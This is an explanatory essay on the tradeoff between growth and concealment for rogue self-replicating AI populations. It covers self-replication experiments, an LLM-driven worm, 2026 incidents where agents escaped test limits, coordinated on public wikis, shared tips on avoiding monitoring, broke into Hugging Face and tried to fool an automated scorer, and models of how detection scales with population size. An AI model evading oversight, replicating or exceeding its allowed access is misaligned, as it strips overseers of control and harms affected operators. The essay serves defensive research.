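# The tradeoff between growth and concealment for rogue AI populations

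## What a rogue AI population is and why growth leaves traces

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents that run, acquire resources and copy themselves outside any human's control. An agent here means a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, sending messages and spending money. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2024 as the "rogue replication" threat model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes the same scenario as a failure of management. In this scenario, a few agents gain the ability to copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown, and the population they produce keeps running after their original task ends.

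A few such agents on a few computers would probably do little lasting harm. A dangerous population would need far more computers, a lot of money and perhaps some human help, and getting each of these leaves traces. The population's footprint is everything about it that outsiders could observe, from power use to payments. The question is whether growth would make a rogue AI population visible early enough for people to notice and stop it before it could do catastrophic harm.

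### Cases that look similar

Malware that uses AI is the closest thing to a rogue AI population, but a criminal who releases it still decides what it is for and collects the proceeds. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, treat deliberate release by people and replication on an agent's own initiative as separate threats. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, similarly separate misuse, where people use AI to cause harm, from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people wanted. The definition used here depends on whether people still control the agents, not on how they were released or began replicating. If somebody releases self-copying agents on purpose and then can no longer direct or recall them, the agents become a rogue population.

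An agent can also misbehave while still running on its developer's machines. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. FAI's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could have cut the power as a last resort. Fortune (2026) reported another case, from March, in which a Chinese AI agent secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

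A single escaped copy is a different worry from a population. *…but have the weights left the server?*, a blog post about the Hugging Face break-in, asked OpenAI to demonstrate that no copy of the model was running on someone else's computer, though it granted that this did not seem very likely. One copy could grow into a population, but until it multiplies, it runs in one place, and switching off that machine ends the problem.

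Researchers have also built prompts that copy themselves by getting an AI email assistant to read them and forward them to other assistants. Only the text moves, not a model. It spreads through assistants that their owners already run, pay for and can turn off, so it adds few of the costs that would reveal a rogue population.

### What each extra copy needs

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a full replica as the model's weights, its application code and the runtime environment, which is the supporting software the model needs to run. Copying those files costs almost nothing, but each copy costs money for as long as it runs.

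| Need | Purpose | Trace | Who might see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Hold the weights and do the computing | A rental account, or unexplained load on a hijacked machine | Cloud companies, the machine's owner |
| Electricity | Power and cool the chips | Extra power draw | Site owners, utilities |
| Network connection | Fetch the weights, do outside work, reach other copies | Large file transfers, steady traffic | Network operators, hosting companies |
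| Money | Pay for rent, services and helpers | Payments, and the activity that earned the money | Banks, exchanges, customers, victims |
| Human helper, sometimes | Pass identity checks, sign contracts, handle hardware | Messages, and a person who knows something | The helper, their contacts, the police |

A population can rent its chips or steal them, and renting requires an income. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, note that today's agents depend on a human operator for computing power, and that an agent able to earn money and buy its own would no longer depend on one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, discusses agents that nobody can shut down and that may hold their own cryptocurrency wallets. Identity checks are the obstacle mentioned most often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, lists the checks for cloud computing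 among the steps that models could not reliably complete, and the cryptocurrency survey repeated the point in June.

A human accomplice could help a rogue AI get past an identity check, but would also be a witness. Agents have already tried to use people without their knowledge. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that models in a UK government test tried to trick humans into inserting malware into an open-source software project.

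Stealing computing power avoids both the rent and the identity check, but it puts the copy on somebody else's machine. Machines that can run a capable model are expensive, so their owners have good reason to care what runs on them.

Air and colleagues put the price of renting two H100 chips from cloud providers, enough for one copy of a mid-sized model, at $5 to $8 an hour, or $44,000 to $70,000 a year. A thousand such copies would cost $44 million to $70 million a year, and their chips alone would draw up to 1.4 megawatts at full load. Copies of a smaller model, each on a single older chip at $1 to $2 an hour, would cost roughly a quarter as much.

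The footprint doesn't necessarily grow as fast as the population, though. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal a loss of control over AI, describes a feedback loop in which more computing power makes an agent more capable. The agent's early attempts to gain power may leave obvious traces, but it may learn to leave fewer as it becomes more capable.

### Measuring size in H100-equivalents

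A rogue AI population is better measured by its computing power than by its number of agents, because one chip can serve many agents at once, and a hundred infected office computers may all rely on the same chip to run the AI model. A useful unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Other chips are converted to this unit by their speed. Nvidia's older A100 does about a third as many operations per second on the arithmetic that AI models use, so three A100s make roughly one H100-equivalent.

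Running a model takes far less computation and memory than training one. To run, a model has to fit in the chips' memory, and each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes takes about two operations for every parameter, or weight, that the model uses. Training requires about six operations per parameter for every token of the training text, which contains trillions of tokens. It also has to keep several times more data in memory for each parameter.

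Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, shows the size of the gap. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

A single H100 running at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need nearly 3,000 years to train Meta's model. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s at once. A compressed version of the finished model runs on one server with eight H100s.

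A population built from a model that anyone can download can grow a few chips at a time, without owning a training cluster. It would need thousands of chips in one place only if it tried to train a large successor from scratch.

### How far self-replication had come by late 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic warned that self-replicating AI was coming soon. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the warning and added that the threat is less novel than it seems. According to the February safety report, AI systems had shown persistence, the ability to keep operating despite attempts to shut them down, only in certain laboratory settings. Two experiments later that year went much further, though both were also done in laboratories.

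Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, published their study in May. Earlier studies had given the model access to the machine it was to copy itself onto, but in this one the agent had to break in first. In each run, the agent worked on a host computer, and a separate target computer ran a web application with one deliberate flaw. The agent received a single written instruction and no further help. A run counted as a success if the new copy on the target answered queries. The team carried out more than 1,000 runs.

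| Model | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes, out of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
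| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. They are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. Their rows therefore measure skill at breaking in and setting up a model, which is most of what self-replication requires, but not self-replication itself. The refusals matter less than they might seem to, because anyone with an open model's weights can train its refusals away, and agents that refuse to replicate would not form a population.

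The Qwen models were better at breaking into a target than at copying themselves onto it. The largest gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs where it did not refuse, and finished the copy in 19%. Its copies did worse when they tried to make further copies, succeeding in 9% of attempts at the second step of the chain and 6% at the third. Such low rates slow a population's growth but do not necessarily stop it, because a copy that fails can try again. The population still grows if each copy produces more than one successor before somebody removes it.

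The team then ran a chain outside the laboratory containers, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Starting from one instruction, Qwen3.6-27B broke into three machines in succession and left a working copy of itself on each, taking 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. The researchers then stopped it. This demonstrated that a chain can happen but did not measure a rate.

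Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes and left traces that a defender could look for, including network scanning, unusual chip activity, a new model server and a large file transfer (about 119 gigabytes for the largest Qwen model). But moving large models and starting servers for them is routine at any company that uses AI, so these signals do not stand out everywhere.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested how a worm driven by a language model spreads across a whole network. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws those attacks exploit stops them. This worm used an open-weight language model, small enough to run on a single A100, to work out a separate attack for each machine it encountered. The researchers released it from one computer into an isolated network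 of 33 virtual machines: Linux servers, Windows systems and small connected devices. They ran the trial 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and placed running copies on 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. Copies made further copies for about five generations, and for seven at most. Each attempt to take over a machine succeeded only 44% of the time, but other copies kept trying after one failed. The worm also read published advisories to exploit flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended, and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts.

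The worm's spread was roughly linear at first and then slowed as it ran out of machines that were easy to infect. Unchecked copying should give exponential growth, which would be very fast at 30 to 60 minutes per copy. The worm went from one machine to about 20 in a week, a little over four doublings, although a network of 33 machines left little room for more.

Most of those copies were not full copies either. Only 5 of the 33 machines counted as having a suitable chip. On the rest, the worm installed its control software and sent its queries to a model running elsewhere. In the main trials, that model ran on a shared pool of chips that the researchers supplied, which may have made the spread look faster than it would otherwise have been. In separate tests, the worm installed the model itself on a captured machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts. A worm on 20 machines of this network would be a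 very small population when measured in H100-equivalents.

### What the test networks left out

Every target in both experiments had at least one planted flaw. A real network has a few weak machines among many secure ones, and neither team tested whether an agent could find the weak ones. Palisade even gave its agents the target's address. Palisade's targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and the worm's network had no antivirus or other active protection. The results therefore describe unopposed growth and don't show how soon a defender would have noticed it.

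The agents also replicated because researchers told them to. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which measured a rise in self-replication ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Both experiments covered only theft. They didn't ask the agents to earn money, rent a computer or recruit a person, so they left much of what a self-supporting population would have to do untested.

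Theft is probably limited by a shortage of suitable hardware. Only a small share of internet-facing servers have chips that can run these models, and Air and colleagues think that finding capable servers that are reachable and vulnerable is likely the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They expect that share to grow as models shrink and companies install more chips.

The worm's designers deliberately left out features for hiding. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a forum post about the experiment, offers some reassurance that such a worm should be easy to spot because it uses so much computing power and network traffic. A worm could make itself less conspicuous on any given day by going slower, but defenders would then have more days to find it.

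## Being noticed, recognised, located and stopped

The word "detection" can refer to five separate events:

- someone notices unusual activity
- someone recognises that AI agents are causing it
- someone links it to other activity and traces it all to one population and its source
- someone finds the computers that the agents run on
- someone stops them

From here on, detection means noticing activity and recognising it as the work of rogue AI. Attribution means linking separate observations to one population and its source. Suppression means removing the population or stopping its growth.

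Any of these events can happen without the next. A website owner can delete strange posts for weeks without suspecting AI. A company can work out that an AI agent broke into its servers and still not know whose agent it was. Police and network defenders know about many operations they do not stop. The events can also happen out of order, because agents may stop when their task ends, before any outsider knows they exist. The timing also depends on the observer, since a developer may know about its agents' behaviour long before anyone else does.

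Two incidents from 2026 show how far apart these events can be. Both involved OpenAI's agents, but the agents stayed on OpenAI's computers, so they were not a rogue population in the sense used here.

### The German wiki

DseWiki, an old German-language wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In May 2026, AI agents began using it to share answers. The researchers who later investigated think the agents were working on timed research questions and were allowed to read the web but not to write on it. A quirk in the wiki's old software let them post anyway.

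Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the agents' first posts on DseWiki to 24 May. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began deleting them, apparently as ordinary spam. Activity jumped on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. By 19 June they had detected that someone was deleting their pages and had started leaving backup copies. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

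The site was so quiet that a few posts were enough to attract attention. The moderator noticed within nine days, but nearly nine-tenths of the edits came at least two weeks after that. Deleting the posts did not affect the agents, which were running elsewhere.

TechSpot reports that the researchers' dataset lists 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages under 3,103 names, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages and 3,700 names. The agents named themselves, and one agent could have used several names, so neither number of names is a count of agents.

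The wiki's moderator noticed the posts in June, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* stated that nobody noticed until late August. No outsider is known to have recognised the posts as the work of AI agents until researchers from a group called the Nightingale collective found them. The researchers had gone looking for AI agents on the internet after the Hugging Face break-in. They asked an AI model what kinds of website such agents might be able to write on, then searched those sites. They published their findings on 4 September, 94 days after the moderator first noticed the posts.

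The posts were fairly easy to recognise as AI-written once somebody looked. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter, lists the main clues. The posters worked faster than people can, concentrated on technical questions like those in AI evaluations, and called one another agents.

The evidence that they were OpenAI's agents was more circumstantial. About half had chosen names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", although anyone can pick such a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, but Azure has many other customers. The researchers also found visits to the wiki from internet addresses that OpenAI owns. Together these clues made a strong case, and OpenAI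 confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own.

It is less clear who stopped the agents, or whether anyone did. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity ended abruptly after the visits from OpenAI addresses. The researchers concluded that employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. But Seetharaman and Satter place the visits after the episode, and their sources said in early September that OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks ago", which probably means later than June. A small team might have stopped the agents without telling senior staff. The agents may also have stopped because their training or testing run had finished.

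OpenAI responded publicly only after the researchers' report. In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company called the episode an instance of misalignment similar to others it had already described. It said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents and promised a framework. The European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters on 9 September that OpenAI had not contacted him.

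### The search for other sites

Other people found more traces within hours of the researchers publishing their data. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his AI agent and had it search the web for the same odd names and phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers who look for traces of AI agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported that the group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

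By 9 September, six individuals or groups had shared similar findings with Reuters or on social media. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that one investigator counted 18 new sites and the original researchers counted 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to put the number above ten. The investigators matched pieces of text, usernames and obscure questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa, across sites.

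The additional sites included a chemistry wiki set up by a high school teacher, two personal websites and the link shorteners of two universities. The chemistry wiki received close to 30 edits between May and July, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. A researcher found on the public statistics page of Vanderbilt, one of the two universities, that agents had requested a single news page tens of thousands of times.

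It took three months for anyone outside OpenAI to explain the first cluster of posts. Once that cluster was well documented, people found at least ten related sites in less than a week, because the agents had reused names and text in public that could be searched for. Related sites were easier to recognise than to trace to whoever was responsible. Axios reported that most of the Swarmchasers' finds were only a handful of posts, and that the volunteers could not trace most of the sites to any company.

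Another case came to light in October, and again the site's operator found it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests (Januschewsky 2026, *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*).

### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some were accidentally given impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages.

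METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The figures are approximate because the three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to use unreliable AI tools for much of the reading.

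According to a technical report by OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, before the attack, about agents scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board. They knew that AI agents were responsible, which test the agents belonged to and where they were running. The staff on call nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test.

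On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the store and caused an outage. OpenAI took the store offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had used. But the people leading the incident response did not grasp how significant the messages between agents were. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July with newly launched agents, and by the next day these agents had set up a new message board.

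Hugging Face probably detected the intrusion on about 11 July, the day an agent first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. I infer this date because Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, and cut off access on 13 July, according to METR. Two days was still slow compared with the agents, which went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

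The individual warnings looked like noise until Hugging Face's monitoring system connected them, according to the security company Vectra AI. Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of 17,000 events. On 16 July it announced that the intrusion had been "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). It had also told the police but did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

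Hugging Face's defences may not be the only reason the attack ended. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, around the start of 12 July, and it doesn't know why. By that morning, all the central coordinators METR had identified were gone. Agent activity then fell sharply, a day before Hugging Face cut off access.

OpenAI learned almost by accident that its own agents had breached Hugging Face. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a separate alert showed that agents had been attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because its intruder had stolen them, and had also found the name of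 an OpenAI server during its investigation. The two companies identified OpenAI's agents as the attackers only when they compared their evidence, about nine days after Hugging Face first noticed the attack.

Shutting everything down took longer still, even though the agents were on OpenAI's own machines. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using the family of experimental models behind most of the attack. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

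The table shows when each event first happened in the two cases, leaving out what OpenAI's staff saw before 19 July.

| Event | German wiki | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Moderator, 2 June | Hugging Face, about 11 July |
| Recognised as AI | Outside researchers, late August | Hugging Face, by 16 July |
| Linked to its source | Outside researchers, by 4 September | OpenAI and Hugging Face, 20 July |
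| Located | OpenAI, date not public | OpenAI, 19–20 July |
| Stopped | 22 June, cause unconfirmed | 13 July at Hugging Face, 20–29 July at OpenAI |

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Some critics object to calling these agents rogue. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the term an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* covers a UK government test in which agents took unauthorised actions online. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," says Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, in the article. In her view, the word "rogue" risks hiding the human decisions that made the incident possible. Leitner, the wiki host, also held the people and organisations behind the agents responsible.

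Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, is also concerned that agents in these incidents repeatedly chose methods their operators had not authorised, at several companies with a strong financial interest in preventing this. The wiki case supports his point, because those agents had research questions to answer and nobody seems to have asked them to hack anything. METR also found that agents joined the Hugging Face attack despite recognising that it was unethical and outside their task.

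Both points can be true, since people can be responsible for agents that do things nobody wanted. If the test is whether anyone still controls the agents, the critics are right about these two groups. OpenAI was slow to use its control, but it never lost the ability to turn the agents off.

### What the cases say about rogue populations

OpenAI was able to end the Hugging Face incident by blocking a test and shutting down some models. A population spread across rented and hijacked computers would have no single owner who could do that. Its victims would be more like Hugging Face, which could remove the agents only from its own systems. Agents were still attacking OpenAI's systems on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out.

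OpenAI also had records that nobody would have for a rogue population. It gave METR about 1,300 transcripts of what agents had thought and done, and the investigators still missed some of the activity. Outsiders tracking a rogue population would have to work from whatever traces it left on other people's systems, as the wiki researchers did.

A rogue population would probably be easier to find in another respect. OpenAI's agents used computing power the company had already paid for, so they did not need to earn money or rent servers. The wiki agents' public footprint was mostly posts and web requests. A self-supporting population of similar size would also leave accounts, payments, and customers or victims.

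On the other hand, these agents were not trying very hard to hide from the public. The wiki agents shared tips on avoiding monitoring, but they posted them on an open website, often under names that pointed to OpenAI. The Hugging Face agents worked on falsifying records of their own actions, but wherever METR saw them reason about this, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. Agents that cared about staying hidden would presumably leave fewer matching names and phrases for volunteers to search for. We can't tell from these two cases whether that reduction would outweigh the extra traces left by a population that has to support itself financially.

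The two incidents show that noticing a group of agents early is not enough to stop it. The moderator saw some of the posts before most of them had been written, and OpenAI's responders understood a good deal about the ExploitGym agents two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the incidents cannot be used to estimate a detection rate, since both are known only because somebody found them. "We have no idea how much is out there," Sydney Von Arx, one of the wiki researchers, told Reuters.

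## How the chance of detection accumulates with size and time

The detection rate is the chance per unit of time that someone detects a previously undetected population. Even without a measured rate, simple mathematics can show how small risks build up as a population grows and which unknown numbers matter most.

### Many small risks

An agent that rents a server, makes a payment or writes to somebody runs some risk that the contact will lead to detection. Call that risk p, and suppose that it is the same every time and that one contact has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through a single contact is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one detection is therefore

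1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each interaction has a 0.1% chance of being detected, the chance of at least one detection is 63% after 1,000 interactions and more than 99% after 5,000. A hundred agents with ten interactions a day each would reach 5,000 in five days.

For some kinds of contact, 0.1% is probably too high an estimate of the risk of detection. The wiki agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and no outsider seems to have recognised them as AI agents during that week. If each edit had carried an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of them all going undetected would have been less than 1 in 400,000.

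The risk of detection can also change over time. *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance* covers the case where laboratories sequence a fixed number of virus samples in each period while a new variant spreads, so later samples are more likely to contain it. The overall chance of escaping detection is still found by multiplying the chances for each period, but those chances now differ. The same calculation should be used for a growing population of agents.

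### Adding growth

Suppose a population starts with N₀ agents and grows exponentially at a rate g per day. After t days its size is N = N₀ × exp(gt), where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, to the power x. It doubles every 0.693/g days. Suppose also that every agent adds the same small amount, c, to the daily detection rate, so N agents have a detection rate of cN.

The chance of getting through one day undetected is then exp(−cN), or roughly 1 − cN when cN is small. Multiplying the daily chances adds their exponents, so the chance of staying undetected so far is exp(−c × agent-days), where an agent-day is one agent running for one day.

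Growth determines how many agent-days there have been. The population adds gN agents a day, so the total number it has added, N − N₀, equals g times its agent-days. Its agent-days are therefore (N − N₀)/g, and

chance of reaching size N undetected = exp(−(c/g)(N − N₀)).

The size at detection follows an exponential distribution that starts at N₀, with mean N₀ + g/c and median N₀ + 0.693g/c.

Suppose a population starts with 10 agents and c is 0.0001 per agent per day. Both values are illustrative, and nobody has measured c for AI agents.

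| Doubling time | Median size at detection | Median time to detection | Size that one in ten exceed before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 10 | 693 days | 10 |
| 100 days | 58 | 254 days | 170 |
| 10 days | 490 | 56 days | 1,600 |
| 1 day | 4,800 | 9 days | 16,000 |

Defenders catch fast-growing populations sooner, but at a larger size. In every row, the chance of detection reaches 50% after about 6,900 agent-days. A population that grows quickly spends little time at each size, so it can become large before it accumulates that many agent-days.

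The results also depend heavily on c. If c were ten times lower, the population that doubles every 10 days would reach a median of 4,800 agents, almost ten times as many, in only 33 more days.

The model also gives a detection threshold, the size above which detection becomes very likely within a stated time. A population that stays at N agents for T days remains undetected with probability exp(−cNT). At the same illustrative c, a population of about 330 agents has a 95% chance of being detected within 90 days, and a population of about 80 has the same chance within a year. The chance of detection rises gradually with size, with no sudden jump at the threshold.

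Cancer researchers use the same mathematics for tumours. *Optimizing breast cancer screening strategies for women with different BMI levels* assumes that a woman's chance of noticing a tumour rises in proportion to its volume. *Estimating latent, dynamic processes of breast cancer tumour growth* makes the same assumption but lets growth rates vary between tumours, which makes it much more common for tumours to be very large when detected. If every AI population in the example doubled every 10 days, about one in 1,300 would pass 5,000 agents undetected. If doubling times instead averaged 10 days with a standard deviation of seven days and followed the type of distribution in the tumour model, about one in 21 would, so the average growth rate is a poor guide to the worst cases.

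### Slow recognition

The model so far assumes that an agent becomes detectable as soon as it starts running. *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance* (Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2019) adds a delay to the same model of growth and detection, and applies it to *Phytophthora ramorum*, which infects rhododendrons and larch trees in the UK. A delay of λ days multiplies the size at detection by exp(gλ), the factor by which the population grows during the delay.

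The team compared two ways of finding the disease. Inspectors could see it about 14 days after infection, while a portable test could detect it after three days. But checking a plant with the test cost £16, compared with £10 for inspection, and the test missed more infections. The disease was growing at only 0.33% a day, so detecting it 11 days earlier helped little, and the test cost 1.9 times as much as inspection for the same result. The test would have been the better choice if the disease had grown by around 6% a day, doubling about every 12 days.

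Delay also matters more for AI populations that grow faster. A 30-day delay would raise the median size at detection from 490 to about 3,900 for a population that doubles every 10 days, but only from 58 to about 71 for one that doubles every 100 days. Outsiders took 94 days to explain the German wiki posts. In that time, a population that doubled every 10 days could double nine times and grow more than 500-fold, if it could find enough computers.

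### Detection rates that do not follow size

The detection rate may not be proportional to size. Investigators might be tracing the theft that started the population, for example, and their chance of success might be the same whether it has 10 agents or 10,000. With a constant detection rate h, the chance of staying undetected for t days is exp(−ht), and the chance of reaching size N undetected is

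(N/N₀)^(−h/g).

This is a power law, a distribution in which very large values are rare, but much less rare than in an exponential distribution. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* credits Reed and Hughes with the general result that things that grow exponentially and have a fixed chance of dying in each period end up with power-law sizes. They suggested that this might help explain the sizes of cities and incomes.

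If the detection rate is a constant h, set so that the median time to detection is still 56 days, the population that doubles every 10 days has a 29% chance of reaching 10,000 agents undetected and a 13% chance of reaching a million. When the detection rate rises with size, its chance of reaching 10,000 is less than one in a million. Two sets of defences with the same median detection time can therefore offer very different protection against the worst outcomes.

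The detection rate could also rise faster than size. Investigators found the additional wiki sites by matching names and phrases across them, and the number of possible matches grows roughly with the square of the number of traces. If the detection rate is proportional to N² and equals the earlier rate at 100 agents, the median size at detection for the 10-day population falls from 490 to 310, and the size that only one in a hundred exceed before detection falls from 3,200 to 800. Matching traces therefore helps most against the largest populations, provided that someone can collect the traces in one place.

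### Risks that are not independent

The compounding formula assumes that each contact carries an independent chance of detection, but in practice these chances may be correlated. Copies of one model would probably make similar mistakes, and a company whose software can't recognise one agent will probably also miss the next thousand.

Suppose p averages 0.1% because two situations are equally likely. Either defenders know what to look for and the risk per contact is 0.2%, or they don't and the risk is zero. The chance of detection after 1,000 contacts is then 43%, compared with 63% if p were known to be 0.1%. After 5,000 contacts it is 50% instead of more than 99%, and further contacts can't raise it.

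When agents' risks of detection are correlated, a first detection is less likely for a given average risk, but it can be much more useful to investigators. They may be able to use the mistake that exposed one agent to find the others, as they did with the names and phrases that the wiki agents reused.

### Defenders who improve with time

A slow-growing population has to survive longer to reach a given size, and defenders may get better at detection in the meantime. *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems* (2018), in a discussion of cancer detection, gives the chance of remaining undetected as exp(−at²) when the detection rate rises linearly from zero, where a depends on how steep the rise is. If half of populations survive the first year undetected, one in 16 survives two years and one in 512 survives three. With a constant detection rate, those figures would be one in four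 and one in eight.

Improvements in detection shorten the time to detection more when the population grows slowly. Suppose c in the main example starts at 0.0001 and doubles every year. The median time to detection falls from 693 days to about 440 for a population that stays at 10 agents, and from 254 days to about 220 for one that doubles every 100 days. For one that doubles every 10 days, it falls only from 56 days to 55.

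Defences can also become less effective over time. *Signals in the Noise* suggests that agents may learn to leave fewer traces as they become more capable. If so, c would fall and waiting would favour the population.

### When detection removes only part of the population

The discussion so far has assumed that a single detection exposes the whole population. But a population may consist of separate cells, as many covert human networks do, and defenders may catch one cell without exposing the rest.

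Suppose each cell produces new cells at a rate of g per day, and defenders find and remove each existing cell at a rate of d per day. A population of K cells then changes by (g − d)K per day, so it shrinks only when d is greater than g. Since the average cell lasts 1/d days, defenders need to remove cells in less than 1/g days on average to shrink the population. That limit is about 14 days if the population would otherwise double every 10 days, and about 144 days if it would double every 100. Whether defenders can shrink the population therefore depends on dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before discovery, as well as on whether they discover the intruder at all.

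Defenders can gain time by using each cell they find to trace others. If each discovery leads them to remove k cells on average, the population shrinks when kd is greater than g. For the faster population, removing five cells per discovery gives defenders up to 72 days to find the average cell, instead of 14.

Early removals also matter more than later ones. Even when g is greater than d, a population can die out by chance while it is small. If defenders remove cells one at a time, a population that starts from one cell dies out with probability d/g. When cells multiply twice as fast as defenders remove them, that probability is one half. For a population that starts from ten cells at the same rates, it is about one in a thousand.

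Cadotte (2026) shows in *Evolutionary AI Control* that unauthorised copies can keep increasing even if each one leaves fewer than one successor on average, because new ones may keep escaping from a growing population of authorised agents. Defenders therefore have to stop new escapes as well as remove existing copies.

### How long conspiracies stay secret

The closest attempt to estimate such a rate from real cases concerns people who share a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, published in the journal PLOS ONE, asks how long large conspiracies could last before a participant gives them away, deliberately or by accident. The chance of exposure within t years is

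L = 1 − exp(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Here N is the number of conspirators, and p is each one's chance of exposing the secret in a year. The expression for φ applies the compounding formula to the conspirators over one year. When pN is small, φ is almost equal to pN, so the model is nearly the same as the agent model with no growth.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. The first was PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated, even after penicillin had become an effective cure. The third was a scandal over unsound forensic evidence at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the lowest p consistent with this.

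| Exposed case | People Grimes assumed were involved | Years to exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
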